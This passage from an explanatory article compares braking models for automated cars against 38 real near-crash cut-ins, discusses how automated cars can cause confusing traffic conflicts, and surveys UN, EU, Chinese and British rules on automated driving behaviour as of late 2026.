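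Suppose the model is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A car 30 m ahead in the next lane, doing 20 m/s, starts to move across at 0.75 m/s. That car has drifted 0.375 m after half a second, so the model can brake 1.65 seconds after the drift began. The gap is then 13.5 m and TTC is 1.35 seconds, so it brakes at once. The gap shrinks by 5.5 m while the braking builds up, which leaves a closing speed of 7.7 m/s. In total, the gap shrinks by

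$$5.5 + \frac{7.7^2}{2 \times 7.6} \approx 9.4\ \text{m}.$$

The model avoids the crash with about 4 m to spare, so an automated car should avoid it too.

If the gap had started at 25 m, only 8.5 m would have been left when the model began to brake, and it would have crashed. An automated car that crashed in the same situation could be excused. But a driver who braked just as hard half a second earlier would have had 13.5 m left and avoided the crash.

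The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises when the car is not leaving a careful margin, and the critical score rises above zero when a crash is imminent. While the critical score is zero, braking is

$$b = 4\ \text{m/s}^2 \times \text{proactive score},$$

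so a score of 0.5 produces gentle braking of 2 m/s². Once the critical score is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s². In the example, this model would not need to wait for a drift of 0.375 m or a TTC of two seconds. It could ease off while the other car was still near the middle of its lane.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues compared both models with real drivers in dangerous cut-ins. Their data came from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. From 685 cut-in events, they kept 38 near-crashes that had usable video and an attentive driver who braked instead of swerving.

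They reconstructed each event on a computer and removed the driver's reaction by holding the car's speed constant from the moment the driver had begun to brake. They then had each model control the braking while the other car repeated its recorded movements (log replay). With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
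| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The threshold model crashed in three events in which the human drivers had avoided a crash. In all three, the other car moved across quickly. The model's reaction time is always 1.15 seconds, and a car moving sideways at 1.5 m/s covers about half a lane in that time. Olleja and colleagues conclude that this model is neither competent nor careful.

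Three crashes in the 24 events that needed a reaction are too few to give a reliable rate; the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 32%. The comparison also leaves out events in which the human driver crashed, but there were only three of these among the original 685, so the omission hardly favours the humans. The late braking is firmer evidence, because it appeared in 27 of 34 events, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0012).

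The drivers probably weren't especially careful, either. Two-thirds were under 35, and the original study found most near-crashes by looking for harsh braking or swerving, so it would tend to miss drivers who noticed a hazard and slowed early. A model of a careful driver should arguably brake sooner than the people in this sample, but the threshold model braked later.

For the same reason, the Fuzzy Safety Model's early braking is not a fault in itself. But in five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Mattas and colleagues ran the model on ordinary motorway traffic and found that it often braked for cars that never left their lanes. An automated car that drove like this could annoy its passengers and be hard for other drivers to predict.

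The threshold model also sets the pass mark too low, because it classifies crashes that people avoid as unpreventable. The Fuzzy Safety Model can set it too high. If it has already slowed down for an earlier, harmless wobble when a sudden cut-in comes, it may classify as preventable a crash that no human driver could have avoided.

Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and checking any new model against crashes and near-crashes. They also point to a model from Waymo in which a driver reacts when events differ from what they expected. BERTHA, an EU-funded project, has since released open-source models of varied human driving for virtual testing, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). The announcement doesn't include how those models perform in near-crashes.

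### Conflicts that the automated car helped to create

Even a perfect model of emergency braking would leave out much of the interaction, because the simulation begins when the conflict does. Suppose an automated car slows because of an uncertain sensor reading. A driver in the next lane thinks it is making room and starts to move over, just as the automated car speeds up again. If the automated car then brakes as well as the model would, it passes the test, even though its misleading change of speed caused the conflict.

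The Dutch institute SWOV describes a wider gap of this kind in its report *Social driving behavior in automated driving*. According to eDriving, SWOV uses "social driving behavior" to mean socially aware driving, such as yielding to others or anticipating unpredictable moves. Its researchers found that regulations did not require automated systems to drive this way and approval tests did not check whether they did. They warn that a car without these skills might block traffic, confuse people or even cause crashes.

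The SWOV researchers think that virtual simulations, road trials and in-service monitoring (the reporting of problems once cars are in use) are poorly suited to finding social faults. Some tests cover too narrow a range of conditions, and much of the monitoring relies on reports after the event. The benchmark results support their concern about simulation, since an Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) car brakes for any planner that pushes in front of it. Monitoring can miss confusing behaviour because a driver who hesitates behind a confusing car and then drives on has nothing to report. SWOV recommends clearer definitions and driving simulators with better models of human behaviour. Otherwise, it warns, "safety improvements may come only after incidents occur".

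TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, is trying to supply such definitions. Its *Safe AV-human interaction* notes that European rules call for "responsible, predictable, and conflict-avoiding behaviour", which engineers cannot measure directly. In the StreetProof programme, TNO researchers express formal and informal driving rules as mathematical formulas and use recordings of real driving to model how people follow them. They turn these models into technical requirements, then ask people whether the resulting driving is acceptable.

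TNO's descriptions of the method give no formulas or limits, but as a hypothetical example, "predictable" might be defined as a minimum time between signalling and crossing the lane marking. Researchers could take the value from drivers whom others follow comfortably, then check it with people in a simulator. TNO (2025) says its models can also help developers select competent driving as training data and show human and artificial drivers where to improve.

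The final step matters most, because Annex 3 shows that an exact formula can still misrepresent good drivers. TNO, which has a commercial interest in the method, has not yet shown publicly that its requirements predict what road users accept.

### The rules in December 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They include a UN regulation that covers automated driving systems in general, not just lane keeping. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation, numbered 185, on 30 July. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

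The new regulation again uses the "competent and careful human driver" as its general standard, but it depends less on fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the regulation relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety management system, a "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after approval.

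Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft deals with "unreasonable disruption" to traffic, so SWOV's finding that the rules ignore such behaviour is becoming partly out of date. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify the paragraph. Under it, an automated car may join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. This is sensible, since no car could merge in heavy traffic without affecting other drivers. But the proposal, as summarised, gives no figure for how much braking or delay is unreasonable.

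Other draft guidance addresses faults that crash counts miss, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026):

- If the system is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road testing, the manufacturer must analyse the root cause. If the system played a role, the manufacturer must show how it has dealt with the causes before approval. This could cover a car that was hit from behind after braking for no reason.
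- The system needs a strategy for detecting and following instructions from police and similar officials, including an instruction not to overtake. The Waymo car that tried to pass a police traffic break would have failed here.
- When manufacturers test with other road users, those people should represent a broad range of real behaviour.

The guidance explains the regulation without adding obligations. It was still a draft in the spring, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says a revised version was due in September.

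UN negotiators also wrote a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the United States, which don't use UN approvals. Its requirements for driving behaviour are general and qualitative, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The US regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but the text would bind American manufacturers only if NHTSA turned it into a federal rule. California banned Waymo from freeways because of danger to road workers, not because of delays to other drivers.

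The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to occupants or other road users. China's mandatory standard, which was published in July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, is more specific about blocking the road. When a Level 3 system has to stop because the driver hasn't taken over, it should aim for the roadside "without obstructing traffic", GlobalAutoRegs reports. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

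Britain requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers, which is the UN's phrase with the adjectives reversed. In June 2026, the government published ten draft safety principles in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The fifth is that vehicles should be predictable, which includes "behaving in a way other road users understand". This is close to legibility, which participants found lacking in the Delft merging experiment. The seventh and eighth principles require safe interaction with all road users and with the emergency services.

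The British government decided to assess vehicles' behaviour instead of setting a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. The consultation closed in September, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

### Objections to regulating social behaviour

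One objection is that the standards are too vague to enforce. Participants in the British government's workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous. But driving examiners already judge people by similar standards, and British officials have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

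An examiner can recognise a confusing stop that no formula covers, but sees only a small sample of driving. If software misleads other drivers in 1% of encounters and the test includes 30 encounters, the chance of missing the fault is

$$0.99^{30} \approx 74\%.$$

That risk may be acceptable for one learner, but every car in a fleet shares the same fault. Examiners would therefore need to work alongside large-scale simulation in which traffic reacts realistically.

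Driving customs also differ from place to place, such as whether drivers let others merge onto a motorway. Britain's tenth principle therefore requires vehicles to take account of the territory where they operate. If a manufacturer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This local focus conflicts somewhat with the government's wish to align with international rules, which lower the cost of entering new markets. A shared test method with local data would preserve much of that benefit, though each country would have to collect its own.

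Rules could also lock every car into one driving style. If the law made automated cars yield whenever they were in doubt, drivers could learn to push in front of them, and the rule would stay in force after drivers' habits had changed. One respondent to the British government warned that people might drive more aggressively around cars that seemed too cautious. This is a good argument against prescribing particular manoeuvres, but a weaker one against limits on results, such as how often a car makes the driver behind brake hard, because developers could still choose how to meet those limits.

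Regulators could also rely on monitoring after approval to deal with social behaviour. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU already handles much of the uncertainty about automated vehicles this way. Its approval process leaves open how they will behave in real traffic, so the public become subjects in a continuing experiment. Some experimentation is unavoidable, because no one can fully know how people will react to a new kind of car until they meet it. But monitoring can correct a social fault only if someone records it. The draft global regulation requires manufacturers to report "safety-relevant occurrences", which may not include a car delaying hundreds of drivers without endangering anyone.
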